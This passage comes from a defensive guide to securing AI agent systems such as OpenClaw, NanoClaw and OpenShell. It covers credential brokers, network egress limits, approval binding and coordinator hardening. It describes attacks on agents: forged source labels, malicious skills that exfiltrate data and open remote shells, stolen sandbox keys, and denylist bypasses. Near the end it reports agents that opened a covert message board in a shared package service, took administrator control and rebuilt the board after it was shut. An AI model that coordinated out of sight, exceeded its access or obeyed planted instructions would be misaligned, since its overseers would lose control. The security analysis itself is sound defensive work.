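A simpler approach is to show the model who wrote each piece of text and let it decide what to obey. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three related systems and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. Most gave it only the message text. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to block certain tools, because it assumes one trusted operator.

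SudoBench measures whether the missing information would help, using 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request stays the same but the correct response changes. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send out a client's contact list. The agent should comply if the system confirms that a colleague wrote the memo, and refuse if the author is an unverified outsider. A model passes only if it handles both versions correctly.

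Without source labels and a list of permissions, ten models passed an average of 5.8% of pairs, essentially by chance. With both, they passed 49%. They refused 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%, but completed only about 62% of authorized ones, often failing because they judged the material too sensitive. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer releases have overtaken, so current models may do better.

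An attacker can also forge labels in a prompt. When Siu and colleagues put a false source label or permission inside a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. They conclude that the software around the model should check authorization. A simple lookup can show whether a user may do something, but the software must also track where text came from to determine whether a web page caused the request. On the workstation, the coordinator can show the mail model a label as a hint, but it should keep the real label in its own records and enforce the restrictions itself.

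### Approval of the exact action

The user's approval is the last chance to stop the drafted email to the attacker. It works only if the user sees the real email and the coordinator sends that same email. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined the link between approval and action in eight agent systems, and in four of them the action could change after approval. The paper also looked for limits on how many approval requests an agent could make during a run, and found none in the seven systems where this could be measured.

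One design stores the complete tool call, creates the approval card from the stored copy, and has the user's phone sign a digest (a short fingerprint) of it. A gateway that the agent can't reach then executes only that copy. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) also saves the full call and resumes from it after approval. The agent can work on something else while approval is pending.

The coordinator should create the card for the conference email without using the model's description, and the card should show the recipient's full address, the entire text and any attachments. The user would then probably notice an unfamiliar address or quotations from Marta's messages. A false closing date is much harder to spot because the rest of the email looks right. A link to the source page beside the date would help, though the user would still have to check the date against the page.

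Standing permissions weaken this protection. SEAgent lets users always allow a particular path, and IsolateGPT lets them permit all exchanges between two apps. Rashidi identifies checking authorization once and then trusting it forever as a recurring cause of failures. If a user permanently allows web results to reach the mail executor, that permission also covers any malicious page an attacker writes later.

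### Files that change after the check

The code executor's patch has a similar problem if it stays in a shared directory. A hostile program in the executor can replace the patch after the coordinator has checked it and the user has approved it, but before the coordinator applies it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Agents lengthen the gap between checking something and using it, because a model may spend seconds deciding what to do between two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) judged that 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks could contain a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Combining pairs of tool calls into single operations cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Together with two other defenses, this reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. A shorter gap helps against accidental changes, but a hostile program can keep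 replacing a file until one replacement falls within the gap.

For a file such as a patch, the coordinator can eliminate the gap between checking and use by making a private copy. It opens the file without following links, copies it up to a size limit into a directory that no executor can reach, and never reads the original again. It then checks the copy, shows it to the user and applies it. If the executor changes the original during copying, the copy may be damaged or contain something hostile, but the coordinator and the user still examine exactly what will be applied. Likewise, the coordinator should read a database message into its own memory once and use only that copy.

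A private copy doesn't protect against changes outside the machine. For example, a colleague may push other changes to the repository's server while the user reviews the patch. The coordinator can make its push conditional, so that the server accepts it only if the branch is still at the version the coordinator checked. If the branch has moved, the coordinator has to combine the changes, run the tests again and ask for a new approval.

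## Keeping credentials and network access out of the executors' hands

An executor can do harm without reaching the host machine or getting anything past the coordinator's checks. An attacker who takes it over can use any password it holds and, if it has an internet connection, send out every file it can read.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes one way this can start, called HalluSquatting. When a user asks an agent to install a skill, the model sometimes requests one that doesn't exist, and an attacker who has registered the invented name can supply a malicious skill. The researchers tested NanoClaw with a harmful skill kept on their own machine. In all ten trials the skill sent the conversation to an outside server, and in ten more it gave them remote control of a command line in the container. NanoClaw users have to add the skill marketplace themselves before HalluSquatting can affect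 them. In separate tests with code repositories, agents invented far fewer names when they searched before downloading.

NanoClaw's developers replied on 23 May 2026 that they already assume this outcome in their threat model. They wrote that anyone who can access an agent can take all the data in its environment, so they isolate agents from each other and from the host. They regarded the findings as further evidence for their design.

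### What the user was promised

NanoClaw's answer is reasonable as far as the container is concerned, because the container was meant to protect the host machine and did. If the developers treated every hijacked agent as a flaw, they would receive reports that they could not resolve by changing their code.

But NanoClaw also promises users that a compromised agent will have "nothing to steal and nowhere to go", and the test contradicted this. The conversation was valuable to an attacker, and it was sent to an outside server. The setting that forces all of an agent's traffic through NanoClaw's gateway is off by default. The researchers were also concerned about harm to people other than the user. An attacker who controls many agents could use them to mine cryptocurrency or flood websites with traffic, and each agent would need only a container with a processor and an internet connection.

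NVIDIA had a similar dispute over NemoClaw, its package for running OpenClaw inside OpenShell. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes tests by the security company Lasso in which a malicious package sent a file of OpenClaw's keys out of the sandbox through a service that the default policy allowed. NemoClaw was in early alpha, and Pearl had to change four things by hand to get it working. NVIDIA considered the report outside the scope of its disclosure program because OpenShell exists to limit the impact of such attacks. Pearl disagreed because the impact had included stolen keys.

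The attack succeeded because the sandbox contained readable keys and had a route to a service where anyone can open an account. The program that sent the keys was an ordinary script and would have worked the same way if a person had installed the package. In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026), Pearl therefore puts too much of the blame on the model by arguing that "the sandbox behaved as configured" is a good defense for a deterministic program but not for an agent, whose behavior depends on everything it reads.

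### How a credential broker works

A credential broker lets an executor use a key without holding it. Suppose the code executor runs its own agent loop in OpenShell and needs the model provider's key for every call. NVIDIA's *Providers* and the description by Abdollahi and colleagues give these steps:

1. The user gives the key to the gateway, which is OpenShell's coordinator. A profile lists the hosts, ports and paths where OpenShell may use the key.
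2. The gateway starts a sandbox for the agent and a supervisor outside it. Where the agent would normally find the key, it finds a placeholder, which is a string with no value to a thief.
3. The agent sends a request that contains the placeholder. A small process in the sandbox intercepts the connection and passes it to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor checks whether the network policy lets this program reach this host and port. It refuses a program whose file has changed since OpenShell first saw it run.
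5. The supervisor then checks whether the key's profile covers the host, port and path. Permission to reach a host doesn't include permission to use the key there.
6. If both checks pass, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key, opens the connection and relays the reply.

If the profile doesn't cover the destination, the supervisor refuses the request and logs the refusal without recording the key. It also refuses unknown or expired placeholders.

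OpenShell uses "broker" for the small process in step 3, which never receives the key. The supervisor is the credential broker in the usual sense.

| Part of OpenShell | Location | Access to the real key |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Outside the sandbox | Stores it |
| Supervisor | Outside the sandbox | Uses it for approved requests |
| "Broker" process | Inside the sandbox | None |
| Outer network fence | The software that runs the container or virtual machine | None |
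| Agent and its tools | Inside the sandbox | None |

The outer fence forces all network traffic through the supervisor. A Docker sandbox has no network, only a private socket to the supervisor. A virtual machine has no network device and uses a similar direct channel. An attacker who disables the process in step 3 therefore loses the connection instead of gaining an unrestricted one.

Web traffic is normally encrypted from end to end, which would prevent the supervisor from finding the placeholder. OpenShell creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox's programs trust it. The supervisor can then decrypt a request, replace the placeholder with the key and encrypt the request again for its destination. If the operator turns off decryption for a destination, the supervisor can't replace placeholders in requests to it.

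NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the layout of May 2026, which protected the supervisor less well. Every sandbox had a supervisor inside it, so hostile code and real keys shared a container. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a more recent summary, puts the supervisor outside the agent's workload. Airlock goes further and uses processor features to separate the two.

A broker can't protect keys that reach the executor some other way. OSV's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) describes a NemoClaw flaw, rated 8.6 out of 10, that exposed the host's environment variables to the agent. These are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts, and they often include keys. A coordinator should start each executor with an empty environment and add only the variables it needs. The broker's software is also part of the trusted computing base. *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency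 team, CERT.hr, describes an OpenShell flaw, rated 9.9, that allowed an escape from the sandbox.

### OpenClaw's placeholders

OpenClaw has a comparable mechanism, also off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, commands on the gateway's host receive encrypted placeholders instead of the real secrets, and a proxy inserts each secret only for the exact host names the user has attached to it. Each command gets its own proxy password, which stops working when the command ends. If an agent needs a new secret, the user can type it into a masked prompt, so the value never enters the chat or the model's context.

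The proxy can also restrict ordinary traffic to a list of hosts, but according to OpenClaw, this works only for programs that cooperate. Programs learn about the proxy from environment variables, and a program that ignores them can connect directly to any address. A placeholder sent that way is useless to the recipient because only the gateway can turn it back into the secret, but a private document sent that way can be read. The list therefore helps against mistakes by well-behaved programs but does little against hostile code.

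Sandboxed commands receive neither the proxy settings nor the placeholders, and have little use for them because they have no network access by default. A user who wants a sandboxed agent to reach approved services can have OpenClaw run its sandboxes in OpenShell. OpenClaw therefore uses its own placeholders only to protect secrets from commands that run outside any sandbox. OpenClaw's *Secrets* explains that the secret store is a database file that only its owner may read. The file system treats a command running under the gateway's account as the owner, so the file's permissions allow that command to read the store. OpenClaw relies on the sandbox to restrict file access.

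NanoClaw's credential vault depends on the same environment variables. Its "egress lockdown" setting stops agents from bypassing the vault's gateway by putting them on a Docker network where they can reach nothing else, and NanoClaw refuses to start an agent if it can't set this up. The setting is off by default because it breaks tools that don't support a proxy. A builder who expects hostile code should accept that loss, because an attacker can use any route that lets a tool bypass the proxy.

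### Closing the network by default

An executor should start with no permitted destinations. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends running the task under a minimal policy and using the log of refused connections to find what the policy is missing. The builder must still judge each entry, since a hijacked agent's log would include the attacker's server. OpenShell can also prompt the user to approve an unlisted destination while the agent works. An approval lasts until the user deletes the sandbox, so using a new sandbox for each task prevents approvals from accumulating.

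Some of OpenShell's defaults are less strict than they appear. If the builder lists a host without specifying a protocol, the supervisor checks the destination and the program but allows any web request. If the builder writes rules for individual requests, the supervisor only logs violations until someone switches the setting from "audit" to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode so that a faulty rule doesn't break the agent. That is sensible during setup, but if the builder forgets to switch, the supervisor will log a theft without blocking it.

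**Name resolution.** A rule usually names a host, but a connection goes to a numeric address, and whoever controls the name can change the address behind it. A permitted name could point to a public server during the policy check and to a device on the user's home network when the program connects. The component that enforces the policy should therefore look up the name itself, check the address and connect to that same address. OpenShell's supervisor looks up the name after checking the policy and, by default, rejects private addresses for wildcard rules, which cover many hosts at once. But it accepts a private address if the user's policy lists the host by its exact name, so whoever controls that name could still point it at a device on the home network. OpenClaw's proxy checks only names. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* explains how to add a separate proxy that checks the address at connection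 time, but OpenClaw doesn't supply one. The executor also shouldn't be able to look up arbitrary names, because each lookup can carry a little data to an outside server.

**Local services.** OpenShell always blocks loopback addresses, which programs use to reach services on their own machine. An executor may still need one local service, such as a model that runs on the user's computer. NemoClaw can use local models through Ollama, which runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA patched a flaw in this arrangement in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that a malicious web page could reach the model server and alter the agent's model. One visit to the page could give an attacker full control of the server, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*. The agent's sandbox didn't prevent this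 because the server was outside it. A local model server should require a login and accept requests only from the supervisor or coordinator.

**The model provider.** An agent that runs its own loop needs to reach its model, so the route to the provider has to stay open when the builder closes the others. Each call sends the provider the conversation, including any files the agent has read. The user has accepted that, but the attacker may also be a customer of the provider. If the executor can use the provider's whole interface with any key, it could send data to the attacker's account. A relay in the coordinator can prevent this by discarding any key the executor supplies, adding the user's own, and forwarding only requests for text from an approved model.

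OpenShell's May 2026 layout included a relay with its own local address for model calls. NVIDIA's current guidance is to treat the model provider like any other service, which the executor can't reach until the operator allows it. Builders who use this newer arrangement should test what happens when a request contains a different key instead of the placeholder. On the example workstation, only the code executor needs access to the provider, because the coordinator runs the loops for web and mail.

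### What an allowed destination can carry

In Pearl's test, approved programs sent the data to an approved host, so the supervisor had no rule that would block the transfer. According to NVIDIA's guidance, each permitted destination is a potential route for stolen data. Blocking individual programs is even less reliable. In the HalluSquatting tests, the assistant ZeroClaw blocked a common transfer program, but the conversation was still sent out through the user's browser.

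Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from sending too much data to an approved one. For example, a health service may need the user's medical details, but a restaurant booking service doesn't. The paper proposes that each task should have narrow, revocable permissions that specify the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. A program outside the agent would check every transfer against these permissions. The proposal describes well what a policy should express, but it is presented as a reference design and leaves open how detailed the permissions should be.

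Pearl proposes two checks at the sandbox's exit. Software would track which sensitive files the agent had read and block data derived from them if the destination was unfamiliar. In unclear cases, a second model would see only the user's request and the outgoing data, and judge whether they matched. Pearl would put most of the checking delay at the exit because a user can restore a damaged file from a backup but can't recall data that has left. In one of the tests, OpenClaw recognized the package as malicious only after the keys had been sent out.

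Checking at that point is worthwhile, but both checks have weaknesses. In Pearl's own test, a secret written in an unusual form got past automated scanners, and the same trick could hide a file's contents from the tracking software. The second model would also have to read text that the attacker wrote. The rule from Lu and colleagues, which cuts off an agent's network access once it has read a private file, is more reliable because it doesn't require recognizing the data. The drawback is that the agent can't go back online for something it forgot.

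### Limits on a granted credential

The user can reduce the damage further by narrowing what each credential allows. The service that issues a token can often restrict it to one repository or to read-only access. The supervisor can add rules for individual actions, so that an agent can read a bug report but not delete it. Some services, such as those that use GraphQL, receive every operation at one address and take the command from the request body, so the supervisor has to inspect the body to tell operations apart. OpenShell can do this for GraphQL. Read-only access prevents unwanted changes but not leaks, because the executor can put private data in the text of a read request.

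Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one leaks. OpenClaw warns that a permitted service may return a credential in its reply, as a diagnostic page that repeats the request would. OpenShell's gateway can keep a long-lived secret to itself and use it to obtain temporary tokens, so a token leaked this way soon expires. An attacker who still controls the executor keeps access, however, because the broker keeps inserting fresh tokens. To stop this, the user has to withdraw the executor's access, which OpenShell allows while the sandbox is running. In OpenClaw, a background command keeps the secrets it started with until it ends, so the user has to stop the command as well.

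A hijacked executor can also run up a bill by making expensive calls to the model, even if it steals nothing. The coordinator can track the cost of each task and stop the task at a fixed amount, and the user can set a monthly limit with the provider in case the coordinator's count is wrong. Limits on processor time and outgoing traffic make the executor less useful for mining cryptocurrency or attacking other sites.

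For rare and costly actions, such as a refund, a person can approve each use of the credential. NanoClaw's vault can hold a request open while an administrator reviews its destination and a preview of its contents. The preview may leave out details the administrator needs, such as the amount of a payment.

### The web and mail executors, before and after

The table compares the example workstation before and after the change. In both versions, each executor runs in a microVM that the attacker never escapes. Before the change, the executors run their own agent loops, hold the keys they use and have open internet access. Afterwards, the coordinator runs the loops, holds the keys and enforces a spending limit for each task. The web executor reaches public websites through a proxy, and the mail executor has no network access.

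| Executor | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can send | What the attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, before | Fetched pages, the model key, unprotected devices on the home network | Anything, to any address | Whatever the model account allows, from any computer, until the user cancels the key |
| Web, after | The current question and the pages fetched for it | That material, to any public website, up to a traffic limit; a false summary to the coordinator | One task's allowance for model calls and processor time |
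| Mail, before | The whole mailbox, the mail password, the model key | Email to anyone in the user's name; anything else to any address | The model account, and possibly money in other accounts |
| Mail, after | Messages for the current task | A draft, which the user has to approve | One task's allowance for model calls and processor time |

Withholding credentials improves security most for the mail executor, because many services let users reset a forgotten password by email. An attacker with access to the whole mailbox can often take over the user's shopping or bank accounts too. The coordinator can reduce this danger further by withholding password-reset messages and login codes from the mail executor, even when they match the task.

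The web executor can still reach almost any host, because limiting it to an approved list would defeat its purpose. It holds little worth stealing, but the user's question can itself be private, as when someone asks about the symptoms of an illness. The coordinator should therefore send the web executor a short search request instead of the whole conversation.

These limits make the system somewhat less convenient for the user. The mail executor can't open links in a message or load pictures from the internet, so when the user asks about a link, the coordinator has to pass the address to the web executor. The sender may have put a code in that address that identifies the user, or may have caused the mail model to add text from another message to it. The coordinator should take the address from the original message, never from the model's output, and show it to the user before anything opens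 it.

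## Hardening the coordinator

Keeping credentials away from the executors puts them all in the coordinator, along with the policy, the chat connections and the power to start executors. If a flaw gives an attacker control of the coordinator, even a perfect microVM around the code executor won't protect any of these.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe one such route through OpenClaw that combined three flaws. A tool let the model choose which gateway address to contact, and OpenClaw didn't check the address, so a hijacked model could name an attacker's server. OpenClaw then sent that server the gateway's login token when it connected. The attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway and add programs to the list of commands that run without approval, and those programs could then run on the host machine. None of the flaws was rated critical on its own. OpenClaw now accepts only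 its own local gateway addresses and one that the operator has configured, and a logged-in client can no longer change the approval list by this route.

Snyk, a software security company, reports that OpenClaw loaded certain environment variables from the workspace in which the user started it, and that these could override settings that control the program. An attacker had to control that workspace, which an executor might do if it can write to a shared project folder. A coordinator should start in its own directory and ignore settings from anywhere else.

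Adding executors also exposes the coordinator to more hostile requests. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, tested an arrangement in which the coordinator carried out an action if any one of several agents proposed it. The probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven. This is almost exactly what simple arithmetic predicts if attacks deceive each agent independently:

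$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^7 \approx 0.85$$

Policy checks and command filters lowered the probability by only 0.10. The coordinator should therefore judge each request by the permissions of the executor that sent it. If the web executor asks to push code, the coordinator should refuse, even though it might accept the same request from the code executor.

### OpenClaw's security advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues studied the 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, another 150 followed in the second half of February, and 247 more by mid-April. The researchers assigned each advisory to one of ten parts of the system, based on where the faulty operation took place. They also identified the stages of an attack at which each part could be useful, and compared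 the code before and after the fix for representative flaws.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's network interface | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing tool calls to the programs that run them | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Four other parts | 17 | 3.6% |

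The gateway interface and the chat channels, both part of the coordinator, account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway had 7 critical and 47 high-severity flaws, while the container boundary had 2 and 14. A typical container flaw was therefore about as serious as a typical gateway flaw, but the gateway had three times as many. Some of the container flaws, such as the unchecked launch settings, were also in the coordinator's code.

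OpenClaw had separate code for 15 messaging services, each with its own check on who may give the agent orders, which helps explain the number of chat flaws. Thirteen of the early advisories concerned checks that identified people by a name they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, a stranger could adopt the display name of an approved user. OpenClaw's automated tests didn't reveal the problem because they confirmed that matching by name worked. The fix is to identify people by the permanent account number that the service assigns. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen flaws.

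### What the counts can't show

On 27 August 2026, OpenClaw's public list had 647 advisories and the list for its rival Hermes Agent had none, although other organizations had published flaws in Hermes elsewhere. OpenClaw cautions that these numbers describe disclosure records and are not a comparative safety score. OpenClaw has an obvious interest in saying so because it has so many advisories, but the Hermes flaws published elsewhere support its point.

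Like Docker's CVE entries, advisories accumulate where people look for flaws. AISLE, a security company, used an AI system on OpenClaw for a couple of weeks in February and produced 15 of the 73 advisories then public. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an auditing campaign with OpenAI that found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in its first week, though the projects were no less safe than before. The total also depends on which list is used. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites over 130 CVE entries for OpenClaw in 2026, far fewer than its advisories.

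Even within one project, each category's share of advisories shifts with researchers' attention. Between an early count and April, OpenClaw's advisories about the rules for running commands rose from 46 to 77, but their share of the total fell from 24.2% to 16.4%. The advisories are more useful as a record of repeated mistakes. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, two of them high-severity and none critical. Several involved permissions lost as a request passed through multiple steps, or checks on one resource followed by an action on another.

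### Trusting local connections

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepted only local connections and treated them as the user's own, although it also required a password or token. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a script on a web page could also make local connections. The script runs in the user's browser, and browsers let it open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program on the same machine. The gateway therefore treated a connection from a stranger's script as local.

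The gateway also relaxed its other checks for local connections. It didn't limit or log failed password attempts, so a script could guess a weak password. The gateway then approved the script as a new device without asking the user. One visit to a malicious page could give an attacker control of the agent and every device connected to it. OpenClaw's developers fixed this within 24 hours in version 2026.2.25.

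OpenClaw made a related exception for Twilio, a telephone service. Twilio signs its requests, but OpenClaw could skip the signature check if a request appeared to come from the local machine. This is unsafe when a proxy on that machine forwards requests from the internet, because those requests all look local. *ASTELD* describes another flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10, in which the gateway accepted a client's claim to administrator rights without verifying it.

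A coordinator should require a login on every connection, limit failed attempts wherever they come from, and look up each client's rights in its own records. The user should approve each new device from one that the coordinator already trusts. If the coordinator has a web dashboard, it should also check which site opened each connection, using the information browsers send automatically. Programs on the same machine can connect through a local socket file instead of a network port. Web pages can't open such a file, and the coordinator can get the connecting program's account from the operating system. However, the account doesn't distinguish the user's programs from a hostile command running under the same account.

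Pirch and colleagues left attacks on the web management interface out of their study of agents because web security research already covers them. The coordinator still needs the standard defenses against these attacks, and a reviewer who examines only prompts, tools and sandboxes could miss an easy way into it.

### Running plugins inside the coordinator

A plugin adds code to the coordinator, for example to support another chat service, and in OpenClaw that code has the gateway's full authority.

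Niu and colleagues measured the danger with SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two systems derived from it. They placed marked credentials in each agent's workspace and checked whether the marks appeared in places such as replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. Between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the system and the model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time in every unhardened configuration, with all five models, because a plugin's code runs directly and even a cautious model cannot refuse it.

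A plugin should run in a separate process with its own account or container. The coordinator can then check the plugin's output as it would an executor's. A chat plugin needs the token for its own service and the messages that pass through it, but not the mail password. Running plugins separately is slower, and it suits a chat plugin better than one that changes how the coordinator manages memory or runs the agent loop.

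OpenClaw offers plugin allowlists, version pinning and installation checks. These help keep unwanted code out, but a plugin that passes still gets full authority. An operator who can't isolate a plugin should read its code before installing it, or do without it.

### Judging a command by its text

Many agents compare each command with a denylist, a list of patterns to refuse. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. They considered seven file operations, including reading, copying and deleting. Their tool, ShellSieve, has a language model propose other programs that could perform an operation a list tries to block. It runs each proposal in a sandbox and counts only those that work.

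Among lists of blocked commands that stopped at least one way of performing an operation, 69.0% to 98.6% left another way open, depending on the operation. One project had blocked six common commands for displaying a file of secrets, but programs meant for copying or comparing files can display it too. A list would need 217 more commands on average to block reading completely. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25, so an attacker could easily run a similar search.

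The lists tended to omit less popular programs. They also often left out programs with several uses, presumably because the agent needed them for harmless work. Obscurity explained few of the other omissions, since most of the overlooked programs have short documentation that clearly describes the operation. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of commands that always go to a second model for review, but even that list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell.

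Chen and Lin use the commands already on each list to infer what its author wanted to block. Some authors may only have wanted to prevent a common accident, such as the model deleting a directory, and a short list can do that. The results probably understate the risk from a deliberate attacker because ShellSieve finds only the alternatives that its model generates. The test also left out network operations.

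A list of permitted commands is safer in principle, but it too can fail if the coordinator looks only at the text. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three ways around OpenClaw's version:

- The shell joined text across a line break that OpenClaw's checker interpreted differently.
- A permitted program contained many others and chose between them by its first argument.
- Some programs accepted shortened option names that OpenClaw didn't recognize as forbidden.

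In each case, OpenClaw checked one command and the computer ran a different one. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting a permitted program directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell reinterprets the text. The coordinator can also offer a narrow operation, such as "run this repository's tests", with a fixed program and options. When the model writes its own commands freely, the executor's boundary has to provide the protection. For example, no command in the microVM can display a file of secrets that isn't there.

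### How much code to trust

NanoClaw fits Anderson's requirement for a small reference monitor better than OpenClaw does. Before its rewrite, NanoClaw had roughly 3,000 lines, which a competent programmer could read in a few days. OpenClaw has 400,000, too many for anyone to read with the same care.

OpenClaw's history supports keeping the coordinator small. It supported 15 chat services, and its developers could make the same mistake about names in each integration. The fixes for Nextcloud Talk and Telegram mostly deleted code. Niu and colleagues tested SeClaw, a security-focused version of OpenClaw, and found that it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by dropping features such as plugins bundled with skills. The benefit varied by model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 22% of the time on every system, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw in two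 of the four attack categories.

Line counts are still a poor measure of security. OpenClaw's fix for its unchecked sandbox settings added 691 lines and removed six, so the safer version was larger. A hundred lines that interpret strangers' messages also matter more than a thousand that draw a settings screen. NanoClaw's coordinator is small, but it had the attachment flaw that could make it delete directories on the host. OpenClaw describes its core as deliberately small, with chat services, memory and model providers in plugins that the operator can remove. Since these plugins run in the gateway's process, a fair line count would include every installed plugin.

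A large, popular project has some security advantages. Many people examine OpenClaw, it has had a professional audit, and its developers fixed the local-connection flaw within a day. A small project may have flaws that nobody has looked for. AI tools also make it practical to search a large program for flaws, but finding hundreds doesn't show that none remain, and complete review is still realistic only for a small program.

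A builder should therefore choose the smallest coordinator that does the job and has active maintainers, or remove unused features from a larger one. The example workstation needs one chat service and connections to the mail, model and repository servers, but not a plugin marketplace or a dashboard that other computers can reach.

### Isolation and policy engines

Even a small coordinator needs a policy engine. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* surveyed 70 projects as they stood in March 2026. It found a policy engine in every project that ran tools in containers (about 31% of the total), but in fewer than a quarter of the others.

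This correlation doesn't show that adopting containers leads developers to write policies, and the survey makes no such causal claim. Projects intended for businesses might add both because their customers ask for them. The survey also doesn't measure whether the policy engines work. OpenClaw has containers and a policy engine, and its rules for running commands still led to 77 advisories. AI agents helped collect the survey's data, although people rechecked 15 of the projects and initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

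Forty percent of the projects in the survey kept no record of security events, and only 5% kept one designed to reveal tampering. Without such a record, an operator may never learn that a policy was wrong. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the 39 papers he reviewed addressed mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

### Human approval

When the policy neither allows nor denies a request, the coordinator can ask the user. A mistake in when it asks, what it shows or how long the answer lasts can make the approval worthless.

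Asking users for approval too often is the best-known mistake. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, so Chen and Lin conclude that a list of commands requiring approval largely becomes a list of permitted commands. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a user who nearly always says yes is likely to miss the rare harmful request. Rashidi describes a review of 290 misuse reports in which users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions. The review proposes a file system that holds changes back for inspection and keeps snapshots to undo them. The code executor's patch has a similar benefit, because one review of the finished work replaces dozens of questions about separate edits.

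The coordinator shouldn't run anything from a new project or load its settings until the user decides whether to trust the project. Rashidi reports two flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had made that decision. One could let the project's code run, and the other could leak the user's API keys. Anthropic has patched both.

Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if the prompt is vague, as in "Allow the code executor to finish setup?" The prompt should name the executor, the exact action, the data that could leave the machine and how long the permission lasts. It should also repeat the user's original request, which makes actions outside the task easier to notice. Rashidi cites tests in which up to 17.1% of agents' actions were harmless but outside the task.

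Permission can also cover more than the user intended. OpenClaw's "always allow" option remembered the approved program, so if that program contained many others, one approval could cover them all. Withdrawing permission also has to affect work already in progress, which ClawBeat lists as a lesson of the Trail of Bits audit.

An attacker can bypass the approval system by persuading the user to act. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious OpenClaw skill that claimed to provide financial data but included instructions to install another program first. The agent passed these instructions to the user, and following them would install the attacker's software on the host machine. The coordinator could not check the command because the user, not the agent, would run it. The coordinator can reduce this risk by showing which skill supplied an instruction and warning users never to run commands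 that arrive in chat.

On the example workstation, the coordinator could handle common requests as follows:

| Request | Coordinator's decision |
|---|---|
| Run a command in the code executor's microVM | Allow |
| Open a public web page in the web executor | Allow, within the task's traffic limit |
| Write an email draft | Allow |
| Send a draft | Ask, and show the full address, text and attachments |
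| Apply a patch to the user's repository | Ask, and show every changed line |
| Push to the repository's server | Ask, and name the branch and version |
| Download packages from a new site | Ask; permission ends with the task |
| Connect a new phone or computer | Ask on a device the user has already approved |
| Share another host directory or change the policy | Refuse; only the user can edit these settings |

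A hijacked executor could still keep sending requests until the user gives in. The coordinator should allow only a few requests per task, then pause the task and tell the user why.

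## Keeping executors apart on the shared machine

Even if the coordinator refuses every request from a web executor that an attacker controls, that executor still shares a processor, memory and disk with the mail and code executors. Executors that run in containers also share the host's kernel, and those that use a local model share the graphics processor. The builder may also have given several executors the same package cache, the same working copy of a repository, or a network on which one executor can reach ports another has opened.

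An attacker can use the shared machine to deprive other executors of resources, read or change their data, or communicate with them through the hardware even when no network connects them.

### A message board in a package service

In the best-documented case, agents that were meant to be separate communicated through ordinary software. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face describes agents that ran in separate containers but downloaded packages through one internal service, using a shared credential. In May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the service, so they didn't need a flaw to do this. In late June, agents did find a flaw, took administrator control of the service and installed add-ons that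 kept working for later agents. The agents' heavy use made the service unavailable on 4 July.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted what agents could request. By 8 July, agents had started another message board on the service by a different route. Their model had trained while the earlier board was active, so it may have learned the behavior then.

On the example workstation, two code executors could also communicate through the package proxy if they shared it. Each executor should have its own download-only credential and a request limit. Even then, one executor could in principle signal another by requesting an obscure package, because the other could check whether the proxy already had a copy. Tasks that must not communicate at all need separate caches.

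### Signals through the hardware

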